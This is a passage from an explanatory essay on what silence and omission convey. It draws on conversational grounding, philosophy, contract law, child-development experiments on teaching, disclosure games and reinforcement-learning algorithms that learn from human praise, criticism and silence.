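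Both papers propose that people look for positive evidence until each side believes the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. They call this grounding. Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The listener can keep paying attention, start on a relevant next turn, nod or say "uh huh", show what they have understood (by paraphrasing, for instance), or repeat the speaker's exact words. Their examples come from a large collection of secretly recorded British conversations. In one count from that collection, people who had asked a question acknowledged the answer with something like "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where nobody can see a nod.

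Moving on is evidence of understanding only if the next turn is relevant. In one of the recordings, a man is describing his students when a listener asks for the name of a boy he has just mentioned. The man goes on to say he also has "several flower people", and the listener drops the question. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the question failed, since nothing shows that the man took it in. Similarly, a request to do the kitchen next is some evidence that the owner heard the robot's report on the desk. If the owner asked instead whether the post had come, the robot couldn't tell whether the owner had heard the report.

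This test is stricter than Stalnaker's, but passing it establishes less, because someone can understand a report and still dislike what it describes. Grounding makes it more likely that the owner noticed, but it doesn't make an owner who noticed more likely to object.

Silence can play a part in grounding at the end of an exchange. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could finish, so Clark and Schaefer suggest that people expect weaker evidence at each step. For example, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes" and the second says thanks. Nobody needs to confirm the thanks, because the repetition has already provided most of the evidence that the number was understood. Similarly, if the owner has said "yes, recycle the old newspapers", the robot can treat the silence that follows as enough confirmation. It should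 not give the same weight to silence when the owner has not answered at all.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. They also imagine a father who keeps testing his five-year-old's understanding of a game long after the boy thinks he has it. The medium matters too, because even a short delay can suggest a problem in a face-to-face conversation, but nobody notices the same delay in letters or emails. A robot that reports through an app therefore shouldn't treat an hour without a reply like an hour of silence from someone in the same room.

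### Can a speaker presume agreement?

Sanford Goldberg has defended a presumption about silence in conversation. Under an early version, which Jennifer Lackey quotes in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), people are entitled to assume by default that a listener who hears an assertion and stays silent accepts it. Goldberg's 2020 book has a weaker version. According to Klieber's *Conversational silence reconsidered* (2024), it allows speakers to expect that a manifestly silent listener has not rejected what they said, unless something like oppression or preoccupation explains the silence. An owner with no opinion about the papers has neither rejected nor approved of the robot's remark.

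Goldberg's presumption depends on listeners generally having a duty to let speakers know when they reject an assertion. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, agrees that they have this duty. If someone at a departmental gathering says that a colleague plagiarised part of a book, a listener who knows that this is only a rumour seems obliged to say so. The duty has both epistemic sources, which concern knowledge, and moral ones, which concern harm. But Lackey argues that whether a particular person has it depends on what the others present do and on that person's social status, so a junior lecturer may have a weaker duty to object than the head of department.

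Goldberg can reply that the presumption already makes an exception for oppression. In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey argues that this approach is backwards, because the theory starts from an idealised picture of cooperative speakers and leaves out facts about power. Lackey argues that objecting is a luxury for many people. If so, a rule that treats them as exceptions may fail in a large share of actual conversations. The person relying on the rule may also struggle to spot the exceptions, since a manager whose staff are afraid to disagree hears no disagreement.

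Philip Pettit argues that when the law protects people's right to speak, their silence can express approval, because they could safely have spoken. He published this idea as an argument for free speech in *Enfranchising Silence* (1994) and returned to it in *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (2018). Mere tolerance isn't enough for Pettit, who imagines a society where any member of an alpha class can silence any member of a beta class. Even if the alphas let the betas say what they like, the betas don't have free speech, because the alphas could still stop them.

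This standard may be stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know what the betas think. Betas who confidently expect indulgence will speak up whether or not the law protects them, but an alpha can't easily find out how confident they are. Protection isn't always enough either, since Pettit accepts that an excessively timid person can have free speech and still be afraid to use it. An owner has little to fear from a tidying robot, so power is unlikely to explain the owner's silence about the papers. Power might explain it if the teacher were a lodger commenting on the landlord's robot, or an employee rating a product that the boss designed.

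Klieber rejects Goldberg's presumption and treats meaningful silence as an implicature, so what a silence conveys depends on the particular exchange. This view is closer to Swanson's account. Klieber's thesis, *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, also examines how people use silence to keep deniability about what they meant. An owner who was content for the papers to disappear could later deny having agreed to it, and the robot would have no statement to cite as evidence.

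### The rule in contract law

When judges settle disputes about silence with money at stake, they start from the opposite assumption to Stalnaker's. As the American jurist Williston wrote in *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, a person who receives an offer generally has a right to ignore it, and courts can't treat silence as agreement.

The best-known case is from 1862. Paul Felthouse thought he had bought his nephew's horse for £30, while the nephew thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. The uncle wrote offering to split the difference and said that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew never replied, but he did tell his auctioneer, Bindley, not to sell the horse. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him. Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley* explains that the uncle had to prove he already owned the horse. The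 Court of Common Pleas found that he didn't, because he had no right to bind his nephew to a sale just because the nephew hadn't written to refuse.

American law allows exceptions. Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) lists three from section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. First, silence can count as acceptance when someone takes the benefit of services after a chance to reject them, with reason to know that the provider expected payment. Second, it can count when the offer says that no reply is necessary and the silent person intends to accept. The nephew might have met this exception, but only because he himself intended to accept, and Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, stresses that silence remains ambiguous even after such an offer. Third, it can count when the parties' previous dealings make it reasonable to expect a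 reply only if the answer is no.

Repeated chances to refuse can matter as well. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, reproduced by Chicago-Kent College of Law, a customer ordered meal through a company's travelling salesman. The salesman could have told him on any weekly visit that the company rejected the order, and the company could have written or wired on any day. Neither did so, and the court treated the company's silence as acceptance.

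These two cases show that legal acceptance and actual wishes can differ. The nephew seems to have wanted the sale but had no contract, while the company resisted the order and had a contract anyway. A robot therefore needs to separate the question of whether it may throw out the papers from the question of whether the owner wants them thrown out, because the owner's silence could settle only one of them.

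### What the owner's silence would need

Despite their differences, silence carries weight in these accounts under similar conditions. The teacher must know what the learner did and have an easy opportunity to object. It also helps a great deal if both sides understand that silence will count as a yes.

The owner of the desk may not meet the first condition, since "the desk looks great" doesn't show that the owner knows about the papers. The owner had an opportunity to object, but it matters much less if they learn about the papers after the recycling lorry has gone. Objecting can also be hard even though the robot can't retaliate, because an owner who has just thanked it may feel petty for complaining, or may not know which papers to complain about. Aird makes the related point in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that knowing one ought to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know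 how to do it well.

The robot can't create the shared understanding by itself. If it announces that it will take silence as permission, it is in the same position as the uncle with his letter. The owner has to agree to the arrangement, or the two have to develop it through practice. Five evenings of silence wouldn't be enough to establish it. But if the robot had held up the papers each evening, and the owner had said "keep that one" about some and nothing about the rest, the owner's silence about a paper would mean something, because both would know how the owner objects.

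Awareness and agreement also affect the robot's estimate differently. In the earlier example, the owner had an even chance of checking the bin and, after checking, an 80% chance of objecting to an unwanted act. One silence lowered the probability that the act was unwanted from 20% to 13%. Suppose the owner agrees that silence means yes, and this raises the chance of objecting after checking to 95%. Silence then lowers the probability to about 12% instead of 13%, because the owner still has only an even chance of checking. If the robot instead shows the owner the papers, without any agreement, the probability falls to about 5%. With both, it falls to about 1%.

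## How do children and adults read a teacher's omissions?

The owner of the desk wasn't trying to teach the robot anything by not mentioning the papers. A teacher, however, chooses what to show, and a learner who knows this can ask why the teacher picked those examples and then stopped. Psychologists have studied how people answer that question, mostly in experiments with toys, puppets and packs of cards.

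### A model of teaching

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes teaching with two equations, in which h is a hypothesis about the world and d is the set of examples the teacher shows.

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, a teacher who knows that h is true favours examples that would leave the learner confident of h. The number α measures how strong this preference is, as it did for speakers in the Rational Speech Acts model. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' theorem for a learner who knows the teacher chooses this way.

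Each equation depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes that the examples are random, work out what a helpful teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. There may be more than one solution, so the starting point can affect which one this method reaches. The model is not meant as a claim that people go through these rounds in their heads.

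Suppose a toy has a tube that squeaks and a button that might do something. A child thinks there is an 80% chance that the button does nothing, since most parts of most toys do nothing. An adult can demonstrate the tube alone or try both parts. If the adult has never seen the toy and is trying parts at random, she is equally likely to stop after the tube whether or not the button works. A child who sees her try only the tube should therefore stay at 80%.

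An adult who knows the toy and wants to teach it considers what the child will believe afterwards. If the button does nothing, showing the tube alone leaves the child 80% sure of the truth, while trying both makes the child certain. With α at 1, she stops after the tube with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44%. If the button works, showing the tube alone leaves the child only 20% sure of the truth, so she stops there with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. Stopping is about 2.7 times as likely when the button does nothing, so the child's confidence that it does nothing should rise from 80% to 91%. A teacher who expects the child to reason like this is even less likely to leave out a working button, so two more rounds of this reasoning raise the child's confidence to 96% and then 98%.

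This only works because the child expects working parts to be rare. If the child initially thought the button was as likely to work as not, the teacher would stop after the tube a third of the time whether or not the button worked, and the child would learn nothing about it. This is the symmetry problem again, and *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) uses the expectation of rarity to resolve it. A teacher can skip the parts that do nothing because the child already assumes this about them, but she needs to show every part that works.

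Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 students, using a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to show a learner where a hidden rectangle lies. Students acting as teachers put most of their inside points in the rectangle's corners and nearly all their outside points just beyond its edge. When learners believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points, they drew a rectangle with those points near its corners, as if a teacher would have placed them further out if the rectangle had been bigger. Learners who had picked the points themselves did not do this. A learner would need six particular points to be certain of the rectangle without trusting anyone's choice of points.

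The game was far simpler than a real lesson, and no participant had a real partner. Learners who had first played the teacher matched the predictions more closely than those who hadn't, so the inference may come more easily to people who have done some teaching.

### Exploring after a demonstration

Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether young children treat the end of a demonstration as evidence. They built a toy out of coloured pipes with four functions that weren't obvious: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and had a hidden mirror. The participants were 85 children aged four to six at a science museum.

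In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, and twice pulled out a tube to make it squeak. In the interrupted condition she did the same, but then said she had forgotten to write something down and had to go. In the naive condition she pretended to discover the squeak by accident, and in the baseline condition she demonstrated nothing. She invited every child to play and work out how the toy worked.

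| Condition | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 | 6.2 | n/a | 1.15 |

The interrupted condition is the most useful for understanding omissions, because those children saw the same demonstration and heard the same words as the children in the teaching condition. The only difference was that they had another explanation for why the experimenter stopped. However, the statistical tests compared the teaching condition with the other three combined, so they don't establish that it differed from the interrupted condition alone. In the first minute of play, those two groups were fairly close, at 3.2 and 3.8 kinds of action.

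A good teacher also leaves out what the pupil already knows, so someone who overhears a lesson should interpret its omissions as the pupil would only if the two of them know similar things. In a second experiment, 64 children either received the lesson, overheard the experimenter giving it to another child or to their own parent, or watched her make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. Children who received the lesson found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard another child's lesson found 0.75, compared with 1.31 for those who overheard their parent's lesson and 1.00 for those who watched the experimenter enjoy the toy. Perhaps the children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned about the squeaker equally well.

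The taught children reasoned sensibly but reached a false conclusion because the experimenter had deliberately hidden three functions from them. Bonawitz and colleagues don't conclude that teaching is bad for children. A child loses little by exploring less when the teacher knows the toy and shows all of it. The child loses more when the teacher knows only part of the subject, as every teacher does when some of it is still undiscovered.

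Other researchers have found the same narrowing, and Shneidman and colleagues (2016) extended the finding to toddlers and to children in cultures where explicit teaching is rare. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated parts of the experiment with a new toy and 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action after a teaching demonstration and 6.2 after an interrupted one. Those who saw the teaching demonstration also found fewer of the toy's functions than children in the baseline condition, but the evidence for such a difference was weaker in comparisons with the other experimental conditions. Total playing time hardly varied.

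Zsoldos and Király also added a condition in which the child found the first function alone. The experimenter then briefly took the toy away and said, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent about as much of their time on that function as children who had seen a demonstration, but they tried 5.8 kinds of action, not reliably fewer than in the baseline condition. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. The model of Shafto and colleagues suggests a reason. An adult who praises what a child happened to find hasn't selected it from everything the toy does, so her failure to mention other functions is weak evidence that there are none.

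There are two reasons for some caution about that explanation. When the researchers pooled the conditions, children who heard a teaching comment tried somewhat fewer kinds of action than those who didn't, regardless of who had found the function. The researchers also replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function by themselves, so the remaining children may have been keener explorers.

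### Judging a teacher who left things out

Gweon and Asaba (2015), in *Knowing what he could have shown*, imagine a gym trainer who shows a client how to weigh herself on a new machine. The client assumes it is just a fancy set of scales, then learns that it also analyses body composition and has many other uses. Everything the trainer showed her was true, but he misled her by leaving out the other functions, which Gweon and Asaba call a sin of omission.

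In a 2014 experiment by Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, six- and seven-year-olds noticed when a teacher left things out. The children first explored a toy, then watched a puppet demonstrate one of its functions to a learner who had never seen it. The toy always looked the same, but it had one function for some children and four for others. Children rated the puppet lower when it had left out three functions. When the puppet then demonstrated one function of a new toy, the children who had seen it leave functions out explored that toy more widely. In effect, they had lowered their estimate of how much the puppet would show.

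Younger children find it harder to read a teacher's omissions. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) showed children two puppet teachers, who each demonstrated one function of a different toy. One toy had no other functions, and the other had three more. The children already knew how many functions each toy had, and rated each teacher's helpfulness from 0 to 20.

| Age | Which teacher came first | Rating of the complete teacher | Rating of the incomplete teacher |
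|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The 28 older children rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever teacher they saw first. The 64 younger ones did so only if they had seen the complete teacher first. Gweon and Asaba excluded another 34 young children who did not rate a puppet that named objects correctly above one that called a ball a cup, but the pattern was the same with them included.

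Young children don't seem to be simply generous to whoever comes first, since 12 other children who began with the puppet that misnamed objects gave it only 9.6 on average. Seeing just any good teacher first wasn't enough either, as 18 children who started with the puppet that named objects correctly still failed to mark down the incomplete teacher. By contrast, when 32 four-year-olds watched both toy demonstrations before choosing the better teacher, 72% picked the complete one.

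Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble thinking of what else the teacher could have done. They have similar trouble with language. Four-year-olds who see a picture of a cat, a cow and a dog all asleep accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but they reject "only the cat and the cow are sleeping". Children of this age were also among those who explored less after a lesson in the museum, so an omission can apparently mislead children before they can reliably fault the teacher for it.

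A teacher may also leave something out because she doesn't know it. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017), in *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, showed 34 preschoolers videos of five teachers demonstrating a toy with four functions. The children could tell how much each teacher knew from watching her explore the toy. They rated a teacher who taught the few functions she had discovered above one who knew all four but taught just as few. They only partly excused ignorance, since they still preferred a teacher who knew and taught all four.

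Every child in that study saw the complete teacher first, and the researchers presented her as an example of excellent teaching, so the results don't show that preschoolers can make these judgements unprompted. The children also rated teachers higher if they left out less, but unlike adults in an earlier study, they didn't care whether a teacher skipped the interesting functions or the dull ones. The children may not have noticed that some functions were duller, or may have assumed that the teacher had a reason for her choice.

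### Adults and missing evidence

Someone who rolls a die six times without getting a six has no reason to be suspicious, because that happens with a fair die about a third of the time. After sixty rolls without a six, the chance is about one in 56,000, and it is reasonable to wonder whether the die has a six. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu et al., 2017) examines how people judge whether something hasn't happened yet or never happens. In two experiments that varied how expected an absence was, participants' judgements fit a simple Bayesian model in which the less probable an absence is, the more it should stand out.

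People do worse when missing things compete for their attention with things that are present. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 126 students problems about two decks of lettered cards. The students saw which letters were on a card and which were not, and had to say which deck it had probably come from. For example, 90 of the 100 cards in deck 1 might have a B, but only 10 of the 100 in deck 2. A B would then favour deck 1 by nine to one, and its absence would favour deck 2 by just as much.

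In every problem, the letters on the card pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. The researchers made the two kinds of clue about equally informative overall. In the first of the three studies, students gave the right answer about two thirds of the time when the letters on the card favoured it, but only about a third when the missing letters did. Psychologists call this preference for what is present the feature-positive effect.

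The effect might have arisen because the students saw how many cards had each letter and had to work out how many didn't. But it persisted in the third study, where students saw only the number of cards without each letter. It may be a habit that usually serves people well. Most things are absent most of the time, so noticing what is there tends to be more informative.

It is less clear whether experts make the same mistake. Cherubini and colleagues describe a 1981 study of doctors in a real clinic, which found no significant tendency to undervalue missing symptoms. The researchers were cautious about this result because the absence of one symptom may often have coincided with the presence of another. The card problems avoid that difficulty, but nobody chose what to leave off the cards. A learner who neglects omissions in the same way would miss much of what a helpful teacher conveys by stopping.

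### When the silent party has something to hide

The teachers in these models want the learner to know the truth. A seller, a job applicant or a politician may not, and economists study such cases with disclosure games. One player has a piece of information and can reveal it or keep quiet, but can't lie about it. The other player then has to guess what it is.

Suppose a restaurant has a hygiene score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and can choose whether to display it in the window. If customers assume that a restaurant with no score on display is average, a 3, then restaurants with a 4 or a 5 will display theirs. The remaining restaurants now average 2, so those with a 3 do better by displaying their scores as well. That lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 display theirs too. Only restaurants with a 1 gain nothing by displaying their score. Economists call this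 process unravelling, and it predicts that customers should treat a withheld score as the lowest possible score.

In disclosure experiments by the economists Jin, Luca and Martin, receivers were too trusting when senders disclosed nothing. One possible reason is that the correct inference takes several steps. A customer who realises that the best restaurants would display their scores, but thinks no further, will guess that a restaurant displaying no score got a 2 when it got a 1. The feature-positive effect could contribute, since a missing score is easy to overlook. People may also carry over habits from ordinary conversation, where most omissions are innocent.

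People aren't always so trusting. Participants in the study by Young and colleagues took a politician's silence as bad news, perhaps because the unanswered question made the omission obvious.

Some trust is also justified when the silent party may have nothing to reveal. If one restaurant in five has never had an inspection, and customers can't tell which, then restaurants with a 1 or a 2 can leave their windows empty and pass as uninspected. If the uninspected restaurants are as clean as the rest, restaurants with empty windows average about 2.1 instead of 1, so a customer who assumes the worst would be too harsh.

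## What should a learner conclude when its trainer neither rewards nor punishes?

A program that learns from a person's praise and criticism needs a rule for what to do when the person says nothing. A customer looking at an empty restaurant window has a similar problem, and can interpret it only by knowing which restaurants tend to leave their windows empty. Between 2000 and 2017, researchers tried several rules for handling silence, mostly with simple virtual characters and small robots.

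### Scoring silence as zero, or skipping it

Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and gradually favours those that earn high numbers. If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, it seems natural to count silence as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that it is unclear how a program should respond to a 0, which is better than −1, suggesting it should carry on, but worse than +1, suggesting it should try something else.

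Cobot was an early program of this kind, which took part in a text-based online community called LambdaMOO. Every few minutes it could do something sociable, such as introducing two users or starting a word game, and anyone could reward or punish it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months and received feedback on only 3,171 of them, about 5%. One keen trainer, User M, liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M 99% of the time. Yet User M gave feedback less and less often, and so did another trainer whose tastes Cobot had learned.

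Average reward across all users also fell, which would normally mean the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues explain that satisfied users feel no need to keep saying so, but add that some users' tastes may have changed or the novelty may have worn off.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes Cobot as treating silence as a reward of zero. A learner that averages rewards this way will struggle with trainers who stop praising actions they like. Suppose praise counts as 1. If the learner takes the right action ten times and is praised only the first time, the average for that action is 0.1. A wrong action taken once and praised by mistake has an average of 1, so the learner will switch to it.

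*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that learns to predict how much the trainer will reward each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER does not change its predictions, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result.

A learner that skips silence gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it treats silence as equally likely after a good action and a bad one. That is right if the trainer is inattentive. If the trainer has left satisfied, silence is evidence that the learner is doing well, but skipping it does no harm because the learner keeps doing what it has learned. Skipping does harm when the trainer rewards good actions and ignores bad ones. If the learner keeps a simple table of average scores, a bad action that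 has met only with silence has the same score as one it has never tried.

### A model of when trainers stay quiet

Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it probably did something wrong. If a trainer only scolded, getting no response would instead suggest that the dog had behaved well. Loftin and colleagues based a probability model on this difference.

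In the model, a trainer watches the learner act and first judges whether the action was correct, making a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. Allowing for her mistakes, the chances of silence are

P(silence if correct) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

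P(silence if wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

The two silence rates define four strategies. A balanced trainer usually responds to both correct and wrong actions, and an inactive one seldom responds to either. A reward-focused trainer usually responds to correct actions but seldom to wrong ones, and a punishment-focused trainer does the reverse. The table gives an example of each, with an error rate of 0.05.

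| Strategy | μ+ | μ− | P(silence if correct) | P(silence if wrong) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

Explicit feedback means the same thing under every trainer strategy. With this error rate, a reward multiplies by 19 the odds that the action was correct, and a punishment divides them by 19. But the meaning of silence depends entirely on the trainer's strategy, so a learner that assumes the wrong strategy can badly misinterpret it.

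Suppose a learner has four possible moves, each equally likely to be right. It moves up, which is wrong, and its reward-focused trainer says nothing. If the learner knows her strategy, it lowers its probability that up was right from 25% to about 5% and tries something else. If it wrongly assumes she is punishment-focused, it raises that probability to 67%. It then moves up again, gets no response again, and raises the probability to 93%. This trainer punishes a wrong move only about one time in ten, and two silences are enough to outweigh a punishment, so the learner may never find out that up is wrong.

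### Working out the trainer's strategy

Loftin and colleagues turned the model into two algorithms. The first, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), keeps a probability that each action is the right one in each situation. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem after every response or silence, and always takes the most probable action. Someone has to supply the two silence rates in advance. If they are equal, SABL ignores silence, as TAMER does.

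The second algorithm, inferring-SABL or I-SABL, estimates the silence rates during training. It can do this because explicit feedback shows which actions are correct in some situations, which lets the learner check how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there.

Suppose a learner considers the balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers in the table equally likely. At first, it can infer nothing from silence, because the two one-sided strategies cancel out. Then it moves right in one situation and gets no response, and later moves left in the same situation and gets a reward. If we take the reward as proof that left is correct, the trainer has ignored a wrong move and rewarded a correct one. The probability that she is reward-focused rises from a third to 88%. The next time she is silent in a different situation, the learner can treat the silence as 5.2 times as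 likely after a wrong move as after a correct one, which is close to the 6.1 it would use if it knew she was reward-focused.

In the general version, I-SABL starts with every combination of silence rates equally likely. It guesses a policy, works out which silence rates best fit the training history under that guess, and uses them to choose a better policy, repeating these steps until the policy stops changing. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

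α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts refer to that action. The weight α depends on how reliable explicit feedback is. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems reward-focused, positive if she seems punishment-focused, and zero if silence is equally likely either way. For the reward-focused trainer in the table, a learner that knew her strategy would count each silence as about 0.6 of a punishment.

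### How people trained the dog

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats, to see how people give feedback. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve places around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog had to learn to run towards the rat. Volunteers could reward it, punish it or do nothing, and they pressed a button when they had finished training.

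The researchers classified each session by whether the user responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and whether the user responded to more than half of its wrong ones. Across two volunteer studies, 125 sessions were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. In most sessions, then, silence was a sign that the dog had made a mistake.

But the researchers had recruited partly from a Japanese dog forum and a Facebook group devoted to training with positive reinforcement. In the first study, users with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The researchers then repeated the task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the 519 sessions in which the learner got at least half the task right, 446 were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused.

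Some of the Mechanical Turk workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The workers' choice of strategy didn't differ reliably between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow, although the researchers had expected people to be less willing to punish a dog. Making the dog cry out when punished didn't reliably change the strategies either, though reward-focused sessions were somewhat more common with the cry.

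People also made mistakes. The researchers estimated that volunteers misjudged about 8.5% of the moves they responded to, and Mechanical Turk workers 3.4%. One participant admitted hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble with the timing.

### Did reading silence help?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two numerical learners, one that skipped silences, like TAMER, and one that scored them as zero, like Cobot. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of the SABL sessions, against 17% and 19% for the numerical learners. But the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which made it ignore silence too, so the result isn't evidence that reading silence helps. SABL's advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. For instance, it treated repeated rewards as accumulating evidence rather than averaging them, and it counted only the last response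 to each move, so users could correct a slip.

The second study is the more relevant test because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of the I-SABL sessions and 23% of the SABL sessions, and it needed fewer moves with I-SABL. The two algorithms did not differ reliably in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the task right. Loftin and colleagues had expected this, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer the trainer's strategy.

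Only 26 people completed a session in the second study, and most were used to training dogs. SABL's success rate was less than half of what it had been in the first study, probably because more of these trainers did not respond to mistakes. The trainers therefore suited I-SABL, and the researchers never tested it against the numerical learners. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues explain in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that users could end a session either because the dog had learned enough or because they thought it would learn no more. Some sessions may have fallen short of full correctness because the user gave up.

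Simulated trainers allowed a cleaner comparison. In one test, a learner on a 15-by-15 grid had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted, such as reaching a particular square while avoiding one type of obstacle. The table shows the average number of steps the learner needed to work it out.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
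|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed with a one-sided trainer, but assuming the trainer used the opposite strategy usually stopped the learner from succeeding. A programmer who doesn't know the trainer's strategy is therefore safer ignoring silence than guessing what it means. I-SABL did nearly as well as a correct guess with the reward-focused trainer, and with the punishment-focused trainer it needed only about 15 explicit responses. However, the simulated trainers followed the model's own formulas and made errors at the rate the learners assumed, and real trainers are unlikely to match the model this closely.

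The rat game also made silence unusually informative, because users had nothing to do but watch the dog, and the session ended when they pressed the button. Suppose the reward-focused trainer in the earlier table looks at the screen only half the time, at random. The probability of silence is then 0.57 after a correct move and 0.93 after a wrong one, so the likelihood ratio drops from 6.1 to 1.6. If she leaves the room without telling the learner, it will count every later silence against moves it had learned correctly. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring silence.

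### When trainers respond to improvement

The meaning of a trainer's silence can also change as the learner improves. Loftin and colleagues divided each session of the first study in half and classified the trainer's strategy in each half. The strategy stayed the same in 122 of 144 sessions. But 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused became balanced, possibly because trainers started to punish the remaining mistakes once the dog was mostly right. One participant described ignoring mistakes throughout but rewarding correct moves only at random as the dog got better, so by the end this person's silence often followed a correct move.

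I-SABL assumes that the trainer's strategy never changes, so it could misinterpret the silence of a trainer who is satisfied and has stopped giving rewards. With the silence rates used earlier, two silences would cancel out one reward.

Several of the same researchers took a different approach in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which argues that trainers judge an action partly by what the learner has been doing up to then. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average if the dog had previously behaved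 badly, −18.3 if fairly well and −10.8 if perfectly.

TAMER, SABL and I-SABL all assume that the same action deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues instead compare feedback to what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 5 and earns praise when the learner always takes the worst action, but it has an advantage of −5 and earns criticism once the learner always takes the best. The best action's advantage starts at 10, falls to 1 when the learner takes it nine times out of ten and the worst action otherwise, and reaches 0 when the learner always takes it. A trainer who bases feedback on advantage will therefore stop praising a learner that has mastered the task, as User M did with Cobot.

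Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the learner's policy in proportion to the feedback, so silence causes no change. Silence causes no change in TAMER either, but the two algorithms differ when the trainer gives less praise. The researchers used TAMER to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer gave it one more reward. The robot then moved forward, because the single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. Under COACH, any reward makes the learner more likely to repeat the action.

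The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it learned only those that didn't require combining several lessons. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which training methods suited COACH, so the experiment shows what COACH can do but isn't a fair comparison with TAMER. COACH also can't learn from a reward-focused trainer's silence after a mistake, so a learner that already makes the mistake regularly may keep making it.

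### Telling trainers what silence will mean

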